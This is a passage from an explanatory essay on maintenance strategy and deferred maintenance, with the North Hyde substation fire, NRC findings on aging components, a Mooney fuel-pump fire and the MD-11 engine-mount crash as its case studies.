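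Airlines replace parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft early enough that none should fail in service, so they have little data on how long those parts would last. The manufacturer tests a few units until they break and, according to Nowlan and Heap, sets the replacement limit at a fraction of their average life, sometimes a third or a quarter. This limit may be wasteful, but an airline has little evidence to challenge it.

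Equipment that is seldom used produces little failure data because its faults are discovered only when it is tested or needed. Existing reports often lack important details. *Plant Engineering* (2017), an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) study of relay failures in US nuclear plants, found that the industry's databases recorded the failures and their consequences well but usually omitted the conditions that had degraded the relays. A finding of "no wear-out" for a standby relay may therefore mean only that there was too little data to detect it.

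### Replacing a part when it shows signs of failing

With on-condition maintenance, mechanics don't have to guess the age at which to replace a part. They inspect it at set intervals and leave it in service on the condition that it still meets a defined standard. *On-Condition Maintenance* (2024), a bulletin from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), distinguishes a part's potential failure from its functional failure. Potential failure is the point at which signs of trouble, such as a crack or falling pressure, first become detectable. Functional failure is the point at which the part stops doing its job. The time between them, called the P-F interval, can range from seconds to decades.

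Nowlan and Heap considered this the best kind of preventive maintenance wherever it is possible, because it does not waste healthy parts. In one of their examples, mechanics check the bolts that hold an air seal inside a jet engine by turning the fan slowly and listening at the tail for broken bolts rolling around. The engine may stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but it needs an internal inspection within 75 hours if there are four or more.

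On-condition maintenance requires that a part's declining resistance to failure be detectable, that mechanics have a definite standard for rejecting the part, and that the warning time be reasonably consistent. Many failures do not meet these requirements, so CASA's statement that up to 89 percent of items can benefit from on-condition tasks is doubtful. The figure appears to be Nowlan and Heap's, but their 89 percent were items that could not benefit from an age limit, and some of those items give no usable warning of failure.

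The delay-time model, a standard tool in maintenance research, shows how often to inspect. It treats a failure as two steps: a defect becomes detectable at some random moment, and the part fails after a further delay D. Suppose inspections take place every τ months and never miss a defect that is present. If D is longer than τ, an inspection always comes in time. If D is shorter, mechanics catch only the defects that begin in the last D months before an inspection, so the share that end in failure is

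1 − D/τ

With a delay of six months and yearly inspections, half of the defects become failures. With inspections every six months, none do.

The delay between a defect and the failure it causes usually varies, so the average can mislead. If half of all defects take three months to cause a failure and the other half take 24, the average delay is 13.5 months. That is longer than the time between yearly inspections, but three-quarters of the fast defects, or 37.5 percent of all defects, will still cause a failure before anyone inspects the part.

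Inspectors also miss defects. Flight Safety Australia's *Ring of fire* gives a rule of thumb of inspecting at about half the P-F interval, so that a part with a detectable defect is inspected at least twice before it fails. If each inspection has an 80 percent chance of finding the defect, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single inspection.

### The fuel-pump seal

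On October 17, 2022, a single-engine Mooney caught fire in flight near Maitland, New South Wales. The pilot made an emergency descent, hit a line of trees short of a runway and died of burns about ten weeks later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight fire and collision with terrain involving Mooney Aircraft Corporation M20J, VH-UDQ* (2024) traces the fire to a rubber O-ring in an outlet fitting of the engine-driven fuel pump. The ring had hardened and lost its round cross-section, and pressurized fuel leaked past it. A second ring, on the pump's inlet, had deteriorated in much the same way but still sealed.

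The manufacturer recommended an overhaul every 2,000 hours or 12 years. The engine had run only 1,806 hours since its last overhaul, but that overhaul was in May 1993, 29.5 years before the accident. Australian rules allowed private owners to keep an engine in service past the calendar limit if it passed additional inspections. The maintenance schedule called for new fuel hoses every two to seven years at most, but the pump and its seals were to be replaced only if an inspection showed they needed it. In its advice on old engines, the regulator told mechanics to look at rubber parts such as hoses and engine mounts but did not mention O-rings.

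Nobody could see the condition of the rings without taking the fittings apart, and the available records showed no repair or replacement of the pump. The only check was a periodic inspection for leaks. The last inspection was 33 days before the accident, and the investigators thought there was probably no discernible leak then.

The policy failed on its first requirement because nobody was inspecting the O-rings for hardening, which is their potential failure. By the time fuel leaks, the ring has already failed. For the engine as a whole, a leak is still only a warning, but a fire can follow in far less time than the interval between inspections. More frequent leak checks would have helped only if one had happened to fall between the leak and the fire.

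A calendar limit would probably have prevented the fire. Two 12-year overhauls would have been due before 2022, and standard practice is to discard any O-ring that a mechanic disturbs. After the accident, CASA reissued its bulletin to stress that "on condition" does not mean "fit and forget". In a safety notice, ATSB (2024) recommended replacing old O-rings before they deteriorate enough to fail.

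Busch, despite his warning about needless work, mostly agrees. He would change seals whenever a component is already open for another reason, and otherwise leave them alone where a leak would be harmless. In the engine compartment, where a leak can start a fire, he would replace seals that may be decades old even if they are dry. The cost formula supports this exception, because a ring is cheap and its failure can be fatal. But c_p should include the risk of a botched replacement, because a ring that leaks after careless fitting can be just as dangerous as an old one.

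### How common parts age

Rubber seals age even when nothing moves. Heat, oxygen and fuel break the rubber's long molecules or link them together, which makes it stiffer. Under constant pressure, the seal also takes on a flattened shape, known as compression set, and stops pushing back against the surfaces it should seal, though it may still look intact.

Electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the voltage in power supplies and electronic controls, contain a liquid that slowly escapes through the seal. As a capacitor dries out, it stores less charge and its internal resistance rises. The higher resistance produces more heat, which dries the capacitor faster. A power supply with weak capacitors may run normally for years at a steady load and then fail to restart after a power cut.

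Current through a relay's coil can heat it 50 to 90 °C above its surroundings, and EPRI estimates that a coil in a crowded cabinet may reach 140 °C in the worst case. Chemical aging speeds up steeply with temperature, so a relay that is always energized usually ages faster than one that is normally off. Gases from PVC parts inside the relay can also corrode the coil's fine copper wire until it breaks.

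A relay deteriorates even when it stands idle. Its contacts oxidize and collect deposits, and its moving parts can seize as the lubricant breaks down. EPRI's maintenance database therefore puts relays that hardly ever operate in the same "high" duty class as those that switch often. Some relay faults have little to do with age. Tin-plated contacts can grow thin metal whiskers that bridge the gap between them. Some relays failed this way within two years, while others of the same model still worked after more than 30. Replacing every relay at a fixed age would do little to prevent these failures, but choosing contacts without tin plating would help.

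Batteries run down through slow chemical reactions even when nothing draws current from them. In the lead-acid batteries that back up many alarms and emergency lights, the positive plates corrode, the electrolyte loses water, and lead sulfate crystals harden on plates that stay undercharged. The charger can keep the voltage looking normal while the battery loses most of its capacity, so a discharge test under a realistic load will reveal a fault that a voltage reading may miss.

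A replacement part may already have aged in storage. Nitrile, the rubber in many older aircraft seals, hardens on the shelf, and military specifications used to require users to discard nitrile O-rings a set number of years after manufacture, even if they looked good. The age-replacement formula starts each new part at age zero. If a mechanic fits a ring that has been in a drawer for 15 years, the record shows a replacement, but the rubber may already be older than the overhaul interval it is supposed to last.

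## How maintenance comes to be postponed for years

Australian rules let the Mooney's owner keep flying long after the recommended overhaul date. Large companies usually set their own due dates and assess the risk when they miss one, but their maintenance can still slip for years. This happened before a fire on March 20, 2025, at North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London that supplies part of Heathrow Airport.

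The fullest account is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on Great Britain's grid. The government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked NESO to investigate. NESO is not a complete outsider, because network owners coordinate with it to take equipment out of service.

### A warning in July 2018

North Hyde had three large transformers, which reduced the voltage from 275,000 to 66,000 volts. Two carried the load and the third was on standby. They belonged to National Grid Electricity Transmission (National Grid), which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales. Electricity enters these transformers through bushings, which are insulated connections filled with oil. Moisture in a bushing can cause a short circuit.

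In July 2018, National Grid took oil samples from the bushings of a transformer, SGT3, during a routine service. One sample had moisture in the highest category in the company's guidance, which indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". The guidance required the transformer to stay out of service until the company replaced the bushing or took other measures against the risk. The company recorded the reading in its online system but did neither.

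The transformer ran for another six years and eight months before the same bushing failed violently and set it on fire. Doble, a firm that National Grid hired to examine the wreckage, found arcing damage and signs of moisture in the bushing. The other two high-voltage bushings had no arcing damage. The fire destroyed too much evidence to establish the cause with certainty, but NESO considers moisture the most likely cause.

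The standby transformer switched in immediately, as designed. But 28 minutes later, damage from the fire shut down the transformer next to SGT3. The standby transformer was by then on the same incoming circuit, so it lost power too. The outage cut off 71,655 customers, and Heathrow closed because some of its essential systems had no power. This was a common-cause failure, because one fire put all three transformers out of service.

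The moisture was a latent fault until it was recorded in July 2018. Nobody used the record, so the fault was in practice hidden again. NESO attributes this to ineffective controls and does not describe any decision to accept the risk.

### Four dates for one service

National Grid's policy at the time called for a basic service every four years and a major one every eleven. SGT3 had its last basic service on July 28, 2018. The company set four dates for the next one.

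| Planned date | Why the service did not happen |
|---|---|
| October 4, 2021 | National Grid gave priority to other work with a higher risk |
| October 10, 2022 | A problem with the transformer next to SGT3 arose shortly before the planned shutdown |
| September 2, 2024 | A defect at the nearby Iver substation meant that the grid could not spare North Hyde |
| May 19, 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November 17, 2025, to suit the overall availability of its resources |

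The service was due by the end of March 2023. After the second cancellation, National Grid said it could not fit the work into its next planning year, which runs from April to March. In 2023 the company adopted a new policy, with basic services every five years and major ones every fifteen. This moved the due date for SGT3's basic service to March 31, 2024, which National Grid also missed. On the night of the fire, two months before the May date, the service was almost a year late under the new policy and almost two years late under the old one.

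A longer maintenance interval can be sound, as the US Navy found with its submarines. After the fire, Ofgem had National Grid commission an outside audit. In *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025) compared the company's policies with international guidelines and judged that only 1.1 percent of maintenance activities had unreasonably long intervals.

But the new policy also applied to work that was already nearly due. The transformer next to SGT3 had its last major service in July 2011, and the next was due in the year to March 2023. The new policy moved this to the year to March 2027, so on paper the job was no longer urgent, although nobody had worked on the transformer. National Grid did continue the extra checks it had begun there in October 2022.

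### Why other checks missed the fault

National Grid also added a survey of SGT3 every three months from December 2022, using a thermal camera and equipment that detects radio interference, which electrical discharges can cause. Neither method could detect moisture in a bushing, though they might have detected problems that the moisture caused later. The surveys took place on schedule. The last one, in December 2024, found no cause for concern, and the next was due three days after the fire.

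A substitute check should cover the faults the missed work might have found. National Grid's policy required measures to keep people on site safe while maintenance was overdue, a narrower aim than preventing a transformer failure. NESO recommended that network owners choose substitutes capable of finding faults that could cut off supply.

The transformer's health score was also reassuring. National Grid scores each transformer from 0 (new and in perfect condition) to 100 (at the end of its life). SGT3 was 57 years old and scored 12.7. Cliteur and colleagues later found that National Grid calculated its scores correctly and from accurate data. But the scores left out the bushings, because a crew can replace them separately, so a bad bushing did not affect them. Leaving out the bushings makes sense for deciding when to buy a new transformer, but anyone who took 12.7 as the risk of a failure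 would have been misled.

The simplest check would have been to read the old records. In December 2020, National Grid issued a procedure that made oil sampling and the responsibility for it clearer, but did not require anyone to go back through earlier results. Searching those results for readings in the highest category might have identified SGT3. The search would not have required switching anything off, so none of the reasons in the table could have prevented it. In its public response to the review, National Grid said it had since begun to re-examine its oil sampling process and results.

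Continuous monitoring might have detected electrical discharges in the bushing before it failed. Ofgem had approved £18.65 million for advanced monitoring equipment on the network. National Grid chose the sites based on factors such as equipment age and past performance, and North Hyde did not meet the criteria.

### The fire-suppression system

The two older transformers stood close together. National Grid preferred to prevent fire from spreading by using distance or a barrier, but there was no room for either, so in 2002 it installed a water system to put out oil fires. A company review in 2022 found the system inoperable. In July 2024 a fire risk assessment found it still out of service and warned that a transformer fire "would not be suitably suppressed". A high-priority repair to its pump had still not been done in March 2025, and the company planned to have the system working by October.

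This was standby safety equipment with a known fault, and its probability of failure on demand was 1.

National Grid replied that the system could not have prevented the fire and probably would not have extinguished one that began so violently. The London Fire Brigade thought the initial failure had most likely damaged the system anyway. NESO could not establish what difference a working system would have made. The neglected repair is therefore good evidence of how National Grid managed known faults, but it does little to explain why Heathrow closed.

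National Grid had no process for considering the two problems together. When it decided to defer maintenance, it considered other shutdowns on the network but did not systematically consider other weaknesses at the same site. Nowlan and Heap's rule for deferring repairs depends on counting how many more failures a system can withstand. At North Hyde, nobody had to make that count for the site as a whole, and no regulation specifically required it.

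### Would the missed service have found the moisture?

National Grid's main reply is that it plans bushing samples separately, so a basic service in 2021, 2022 or 2024 would not necessarily have included one. NESO answers that the transformer would have been switched off for the service, so a crew could have taken samples then.

Both points are fair. Sampling a bushing also requires a shutdown, so each lost date was a lost chance to take a sample, whatever the service itself included. But the 2018 service went ahead, the samples revealed the moisture, and National Grid still left the bushing in place. It might have responded to another sample the same way. The delays mattered mainly because they removed chances to correct the earlier mistake.

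The audit suggests how a result can be lost in this way. Cliteur and colleagues report that software creates some repair jobs automatically from visual inspections, but engineers have to create others by hand after assessing data on the equipment's condition. Those repairs depend on somebody noticing the result and starting the job. The auditors reviewed the equipment with the worst health indicators and found no repair that National Grid had missed through human error. This is only limited reassurance about a case like SGT3, because the health score leaves out bushings.

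### How reasonable delays add up

Each reason for postponing SGT3's service is plausible by itself. Much of the difficulty was getting access, because a crew can service a transformer only when it is switched off, and it can be switched off only when other equipment can carry the load. In the audit, 93.8 percent of oil samples from transformers' main tanks were on time, but only 72.8 percent of bushing samples (67 of 92) were. Cliteur and colleagues attribute the difference to the shutdowns that bushing samples require. The company deferred 10.8 percent of all required jobs, and about three-quarters of those deferrals were for lack of access.

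Faults elsewhere also reduced the chances to service SGT3, and two of its maintenance dates fell through because other equipment had developed problems. If deferred maintenance leads to more breakdowns, those breakdowns will take up the spare capacity that crews need for maintenance, and more work will be postponed. The best time to service a transformer is when everything around it is working, but the service seems least urgent then.

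Maintenance was first postponed to make way for work on higher-risk faults. Putting the most dangerous faults first is good practice, but it works only if the list of known faults is complete. The transformer, SGT3, had a reading that meant it should have been kept switched off. If that reading had been on the list, SGT3 would probably have been near the top.

The consequences of postponing maintenance are also harder to see than those of doing it. A shutdown takes a crew and reduces the network's spare capacity on a known date, while the harm from waiting has no date and will probably never happen. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to NESO's North Hyde Report* (2025), the North Hyde fire was the first in a working transformer of this class since 2013. National Grid's maintenance figures for May 2025 covered 805 transformers. If the fleet was about that size throughout,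 there was roughly one such fire in 10,000 transformer-years. Even if a year's delay tripled the risk for one transformer, the planner who approved it would almost certainly see no harm and learn nothing from the result.

One delay also does little to prevent the next. Suppose each planned job has a 10.8 percent chance of deferral, regardless of past deferrals. The chance that a job misses three dates in a row is then 0.108³, or about one in 800. In a fleet of 805 transformers, each with one service to schedule, about one would miss three in a row by chance alone. The real number is probably higher, because a site that is hard to switch off one year will often be hard to switch off the next. A company can prevent long delays only by raising a job's priority each time it misses a date.

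### When the target allows a backlog

National Grid aimed to keep at least 85 percent of its equipment within the normal maintenance cycle, with the rest under a risk assessment for deferred work. In May 2025, 697 of its 805 transformers, or 87 percent, were within the cycle and 108 were not. The company was meeting its target and would still have met it if another 12 transformers had fallen behind.

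Some allowance is necessary, because a company that could never defer a job might have to switch off a transformer that the grid needs. But a percentage treats a job that is a month late the same as one that is years late, and a site with a spare the same as one with broken fire protection. A limit on how late any one job may be, stricter at sites with other known faults, would address the danger more directly.

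Several other measures can look good while old work remains undone. Cliteur and colleagues found that 592 of 593 basic, intermediate and major maintenance jobs were done within their intervals, a compliance rate of 99.8 percent. They counted deferrals separately, so this rate can be high even when the backlog is large. They also could not tell from the data how long replanned jobs took to complete.

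Repairs that follow from an inspection had no due dates, so the auditors could not calculate how many were late, though they noted that National Grid was not unusual in this. Given the fire, this is the most worrying of their findings, because acting on the 2018 sample was a job of this kind. A company can report that nearly all its inspections were on time without measuring how promptly it fixes the faults they find.

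The consultancy DNV carried out the audit and concluded that, overall, National Grid followed good practice in managing its equipment. This is consistent with the events at North Hyde, since a generally well-run company can still miss one serious reading among thousands of jobs. The fire alone is therefore poor evidence of how widespread such lapses are.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives an influential explanation of how organizations come to accept danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and approved more flights. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued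 that the people involved believed they were following proper procedure, though outsiders later saw a clear departure from safe practice.

Her explanation requires people to see a warning repeatedly and grow used to it, so it fits some parts of the North Hyde case better than others. There is no sign that anyone at National Grid discussed the moisture reading year after year and became comfortable with it. As far as the evidence shows, the company lost track of the reading. The remedy for that is a list that keeps each item open until someone deals with it, whereas a company that has grown used to a danger needs someone to challenge its judgment.

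The broken fire-suppression system is a closer match. National Grid knew about the fault in 2022, was warned again in 2024, and kept the transformers running. More than two years without a fire may have made the repair seem less urgent, or the managers may have had trouble getting the work done. No published evidence shows what they thought.

The maintenance backlog is harder to classify. Most of the delay to SGT3's service was within company policy, which allowed deferrals with a risk assessment. Vaughan's account can accommodate this, because she was interested in departures that had become official. But showing that National Grid's standards had drifted would require knowing why it chose 15 percent as the limit and lengthened the intervals in 2023. Engineering data might justify both decisions.

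### Maintenance budgets

A shortage of money is an obvious possible cause of late maintenance. Ofgem limits what National Grid may charge its customers, and before the price period that began in 2021, the two disagreed about how much spending the network needed. National Grid commissioned DNV GL's *Penny Wise*, which warned that Ofgem's proposed cuts could lead to a "fix-on-fail" strategy, in which a company repairs equipment only after it breaks. The paper supported National Grid's case for a larger budget, so it is weak evidence that cuts cause neglect. DNV GL later shortened its name to DNV and carried out the 2025 audit.

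The reasons recorded at North Hyde give little direct support to the budget explanation. Three of the four dates were missed because of competing work or faults elsewhere, and only the last change concerned the company's resources. Money may still have mattered indirectly, because tight budgets tend to leave a network with fewer spare transformers and crews, which makes it harder to take equipment out of service for maintenance.

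An owner will also wait longer to replace equipment than is best for everyone if it counts only its own losses in the age-replacement formula, because that leaves out most of what a closed airport costs airlines and passengers. Penalties can correct part of this if they are large enough and likely enough to affect decisions before a failure.

### The regulator's response

One such payment concerned Harker, another National Grid substation, near Carlisle in northern England. Ofgem's *Decision of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority to close its investigation* (2026) found that, from November 2016 to November 2021, the company failed to monitor, maintain and repair some of the site's foundations and support structures. In places the concrete had broken away and exposed the steel inside.

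A fault can go unrepaired for years even when it is plainly visible, as this damage was. National Grid accepted that it should have inspected the structures more formally and thoroughly. It had also planned the repairs poorly and not obtained enough spare parts. This contributed to a halt in upgrade work at the site, and some local generators were connected late. The company made the repairs in 2022. In March 2026 it agreed to pay £20 million into a fund for energy-related charitable projects, and Ofgem closed the case.

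Two days before announcing that settlement, Ofgem asked National Grid to act on the audit's findings. Its letter, *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), called for a better way to escalate deferred jobs and for indicators to track their progress. It also asked the company to find out why bushing samples were late and to remove any ambiguity from its guidance on bushings.

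National Grid (2026) replied that it had already clarified the guidance and would strengthen the escalation process by the end of April. A new computer system, due to start in 2026, would address the lapse of 2018 by giving follow-up repairs target dates. National Grid also stressed the difficulty of arranging shutdowns, a process NESO had begun to reform. Easier shutdowns would address the missed services that followed the lapse.

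On July 2, 2025, Ofgem (2025) announced an enforcement investigation into whether National Grid broke the law at North Hyde, describing the cause of the fire as a "preventable, technical fault". The case page, *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations*, still listed the investigation as open in March 2026 and noted that opening it did not imply any finding against the company.

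## Long-standing faults in nuclear plants, an airliner and an oil well

At North Hyde, National Grid lost track of a warning for more than six years. Faults can last as long for other reasons. Owners of nuclear plants have kept parts in service long after they should have replaced them. Boeing knew that a bearing on one of its airliners could break, but misjudged the consequences. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, both halves of a duplicated emergency system were faulty, apparently without anyone knowing.

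### Nuclear parts past their service life

In 2012 the Operating Experience Branch of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, reviewed 105 records of age-related equipment failures from 2007 to 2011. In more than 75 percent of them, the part had either exceeded its recommended service life or was "effectively run-to-failure", meaning that the owner had used it until it broke. Lochbaum (2014) quotes this result in *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Excuses*, written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists.

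The figure depends heavily on how the branch chose its records. It looked only at failures that someone had attributed to aging, in active components that mattered to safety. Active components are parts that move or change state to do their job, such as relays, switches and diesel generators. Of the 105 records, 77 were findings by NRC inspectors, and most of the others were reports from plant owners. An engineer is more likely to blame age when a relay is 30 years old than when it is three, so this selection favors old parts.

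The 75 percent is therefore a share of failures that people had already attributed to age. To calculate the chance that an old part will fail, the branch would also have needed to know how many old parts were still working. In a hypothetical plant where 10 percent of the parts are past their recommended life and produce 75 percent of the failures, an old part is 27 times as likely to fail as a newer one. If 60 percent of the parts were past their recommended life, the same 75 percent would make an old part only twice as likely to fail.

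People also misquote the figure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Bathtub Safety* applies it to parts that had outlasted the manufacturer's recommended life, but the figure also includes parts run to failure for other reasons. The NRC branch gave a lower share, more than two-thirds, for parts left in service well beyond their expected life.

The number of records is a poor guide to how common such failures are. The country has about 100 reactors, so 105 failures in five years is roughly one per reactor. But plants have to report only failures that meet certain criteria, and according to the NRC's own auditors, for each safety-related failure that meets them, several do not. The branch also saw a notable increase since 2009 in failures of normally reliable parts after more than 15 years of service. But when the NRC's research office looked at a separate study of industry data, it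 could not tell whether age-related failures were increasing. The increase the branch saw may also partly reflect inspectors paying more attention to aging and so finding more of it.

The individual cases are better evidence of how parts get so old. At Waterford in Louisiana, electronic controls for the cooling towers failed in 2011 after 25 years, because the owner had deleted their replacement from the maintenance program. At Catawba in South Carolina, safety valves failed in 2009, and nobody had maintained them since the plant started up in 1985. At Brunswick in North Carolina, a relay controlling an emergency diesel generator failed in 2007 after the owner deferred its maintenance.

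Some old parts fail in obvious ways. In 2010 a pressure switch failed 39 years after it was installed, which automatically shut down a reactor. Failures in standby equipment can be harder to notice. In another case that year, a plant had not replaced or monitored a relay as often as it should have. When the plant lost part of its electrical supply, the emergency generator could not power the safety systems because the relay had failed.

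### The Inspector General's audit

The 2012 review led to a dispute inside the NRC about whether the agency would notice a growing problem with old parts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Active Component Aging* (2013) found that the agency had no systematic way to collect data on age-related failures and look for trends. Individual offices had started their own projects, which senior managers often did not know about. One senior manager believed staff were acting on the 2012 review, but the regional managers he named as familiar with it did not know its details.

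The agency's staff rejected the audit's recommendations, arguing that the existing oversight program, which dates from 2000, already dealt with aging. Under that program, inspectors focus on how well a plant performs and how its owner responds to failures. Owners must also report serious failures, so the staff thought the agency would see any dangerous trend without a separate program.

The auditors replied that the NRC had never checked this. It last evaluated the subject in 1996 and concluded that aging of active parts was generally not a significant problem, because plants maintained them well and replaced them in time. But the NRC did not inspect maintenance programs directly and comprehensively, so it could not be sure that this was still true. During extra inspections at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, after a flood and other troubles, inspectors found many aging problems, which routine inspections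 did not focus on.

The staff had also claimed that nearly all the data in the 2012 review came from inspections in which the NRC had cited violations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that about a quarter of the failures came from owners' reports and that more than half had led to no violation. Inspectors had cited only three of the 105 failures under the rule that requires owners to monitor whether their maintenance works.

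The auditors concluded that neither they nor the NRC could tell whether the agency's oversight was effective. That is a serious criticism of a safety regulator, but it is narrower than Lochbaum's claim that the audit proves the NRC was failing to enforce its rules.

### Oil filters at Prairie Island

By 2025 the NRC was inspecting plants specifically for age-related degradation. The NRC's *Prairie Island Nuclear Generating Plant* (2025) describes one such inspection at a plant in Minnesota. An emergency diesel generator there had pairs of oil filters, with one filter in each pair in use and the other on standby. Every two years, mechanics were supposed to switch to the standby filter and replace the old one. The plant allowed six months' grace, after which it required a formal deferral with a technical justification.

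In March 2025 the inspectors found two filters that had been in use since March 2021. Maintenance had come due twice in that time. Both times, mechanics marked the filter replacement "not applicable", and the plant recorded the whole job as complete. Replacement parts had not been available. Nobody filed a deferral, so no engineer had to decide whether the filters could safely stay in for another two years.

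The plant fixed the immediate problem by switching to clean standby filters already installed beside the old ones. The NRC rated the finding Green, its lowest level of safety significance, because the generator still worked. The evidence therefore suggests a record-keeping failure more than a near-accident. However, the missed work also weakened a justification used in the plant's license renewal, where the owner had said the filters needed no separate aging review because they were replaced regularly.

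The same inspection found a known fault that had lasted longer. Tests in 2018 had shown that a valve drive in the emergency cooling-water system was losing torque. As at North Hyde, the fault had been recorded, but the owner had still not corrected it.

In all, the NRC inspectors made seven findings, all Green, from nine samples of equipment. That ratio can't be applied to the rest of the plant, because the NRC manual for these inspections directs teams toward equipment with a history of failures or aging problems, where faults are more likely.

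### An emergency pump at V.C. Summer

A turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump runs on steam and supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply fails. A governor controls the turbine's speed by partly closing a steam valve, and a separate trip device shuts off the steam if the turbine runs too fast. The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina has one such pump, and in 2025 two parts of it failed for lack of suitable maintenance.

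On November 12, 2025, the turbine started for a routine quarterly test, ran too fast and tripped. Technicians found that worn, misaligned and wrongly installed parts in the linkage between the governor and the steam valve had made the valve bind. In its *Response to Apparent Violation* (2026), the owner, Dominion Energy South Carolina, admitted that it had not scheduled suitable preventive maintenance for the linkage and had therefore missed the wear. The NRC had provisionally rated the finding White, meaning low to moderate safety significance, but the company argued for the lower rating of Green.

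It argued that the test was harder on the linkage than an emergency would have been. The pump delivers about twice as much water in an emergency as in the test, so the turbine carries a heavier load and speeds up more slowly. The steam valve also has less far to close, because it settles at about 18 percent open in an emergency and 13 percent in the test. Consultants calculated that, even with the worn linkage, the turbine would have peaked about 400 revolutions per minute below its trip speed in an emergency. The pump had also worked in a real shutdown on October 14, four weeks before the failed test, and nobody had repaired or adjusted it in between.

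The argument is reasonable, because a proof test can be harsher than a real demand as well as gentler. But the October success is weak evidence by itself, because even if the worn linkage had given the pump an even chance of failing on each start, the pump would still have worked half the time. The plant's computer had also stopped recording for part of that event, so the consultants had to rely mainly on a model of how the pump would behave. The NRC had questioned whether such a model could represent friction that sticks and then slips. The company answered that two starts before any repair had produced very similar pressure readings, which suggests that the binding was consistent, at least in the test arrangement.

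The NRC seems not to have been persuaded. Its *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter and inspection report of July 14, mentions another White finding dated June 29, which is almost certainly the link.

The July report deals with the trip device, which had caused an earlier test failure. The owner had not refurbished it since 2006. Mechanics periodically overhauled the pump, but their instructions did not include inspecting or refurbishing the device. The company later identified three missed chances to notice this: an overhaul in 2011, a review of an NRC notice in 2014, and an unexplained trip in March 2025. That trip happened during a test after maintenance, and staff gave it too low a priority to require a proper investigation.

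The trip device protects the turbine, but if it operates when it shouldn't, the reactor loses the pump. Neglecting a small protective part can therefore disable the larger equipment that depends on it. The company now plans to replace key parts of the device every ten and a half years. They had gone about twice that long without refurbishment. NRC (2026) still concluded that the plant operated safely in 2025, although the agency had increased its oversight because of the pump.

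### The MD-11 engine mount

At the V.C. Summer nuclear plant, a maintenance schedule left out important parts. Boeing knew that a part on the MD-11 aircraft was breaking but thought the rest of the structure would hold. On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo flight lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed within seconds, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

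The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held a hearing on the crash in May 2026. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that testimony and documents traced the accident to a steel bearing in the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The bearing sat inside two side-by-side metal lugs, and a bolt through it joined them to the wing. Cracks started at a lubrication groove in the bearing's outer ring and eventually split the ring. The broken ring no longer spread the load evenly between the lugs, which also cracked until both broke.

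The bearing is a structural part that carries load on every flight, so it has no probability of failure on demand, as a smoke alarm or a shutdown relay does. But its fracture could be latent, because the lugs enclosed the ring and the engine stayed in place after the ring broke. The design also relied on a form of redundancy, since Boeing expected one lug to hold if the other failed. A broken bearing was a common cause of failure because it could damage both lugs.

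Boeing received the first known report in 2002. The ring had broken in half and bent one of the lugs, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the surrounding bulkhead at the next major maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that the case went through Boeing's internal safety review. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the case, so its witnesses could not explain the decision.

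In September 2007, mechanics found another broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had flown only 6,058 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing). This time Boeing's safety board did consider the bearing, but it concluded that the problem was "not a safety issue" because a crack in a lug would hardly grow and the other lug would hold. Boeing also pointed to alternating visual inspections, which brought a mechanic to the assembly every 30 months. Melanie Violette, a safety adviser at the FAA, testified that the reports Boeing shared with the agency had not mentioned that a lug had actually cracked. She said the decision might have been different if they had.

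Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and in May 2008 sent operators a service letter recommending the new part. Manufacturers usually use service letters for routine information and service bulletins for urgent problems. The letter mentioned one broken bearing but no cracked lug and described the existing inspections as sufficient. UPS decided that the letter required no action.

Within nine months Boeing had three more reports of trouble with the bearing, at least one involving a bent lug. Its updated letter of February 2011 still did not mention damage to the lugs, and UPS again took no action. According to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026), David Springer, who oversees the airline's aircraft engineering, testified that the letters had made the problem sound "almost benign". UPS has an interest in blaming Boeing, but the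 omission from the letters supports his account. A broken bearing that mechanics can replace at the next visit is much less serious than one that damages both supports of an engine.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let operators wait longer before their first advanced inspection, which can find cracks a mechanic can't see, of 104 parts of the MD-11's structure, including the lugs. Boeing supported the request with calculations of fatigue life. For the lugs, the FAA agreed to move the first inspection from 19,900 to 29,260 cycles, nearly five times the number at which the 2007 aircraft already had a crack.

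The change may have postponed an advanced inspection of the aircraft that crashed at Louisville. NTD reports that mechanics last inspected the relevant parts closely in October 2021 and that the next detailed inspection was about 7,000 cycles away. If that inspection was due at or near the new limit, the aircraft had already passed 19,900 cycles and would have needed an advanced inspection before the crash under the old limit. Whether that inspection would have found anything depends on when the lugs began to crack.

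The FAA had little chance to see a pattern. Besides the accident, investigators found ten failures of the bearing. Operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two that they reported to both. They reported one to neither. NTD places the ten failures in the past 15 years, but Aviation Week & Space Technology describes cases going back to 2002. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over years would not have shown a trend. Boeing alone sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to mandatory orders.

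Counting reports was perhaps the wrong approach anyway. The engine mount's safety depended on an assumption that the 2007 crack contradicted, so one accurate report could have been enough to prompt a review of the mount's safety.

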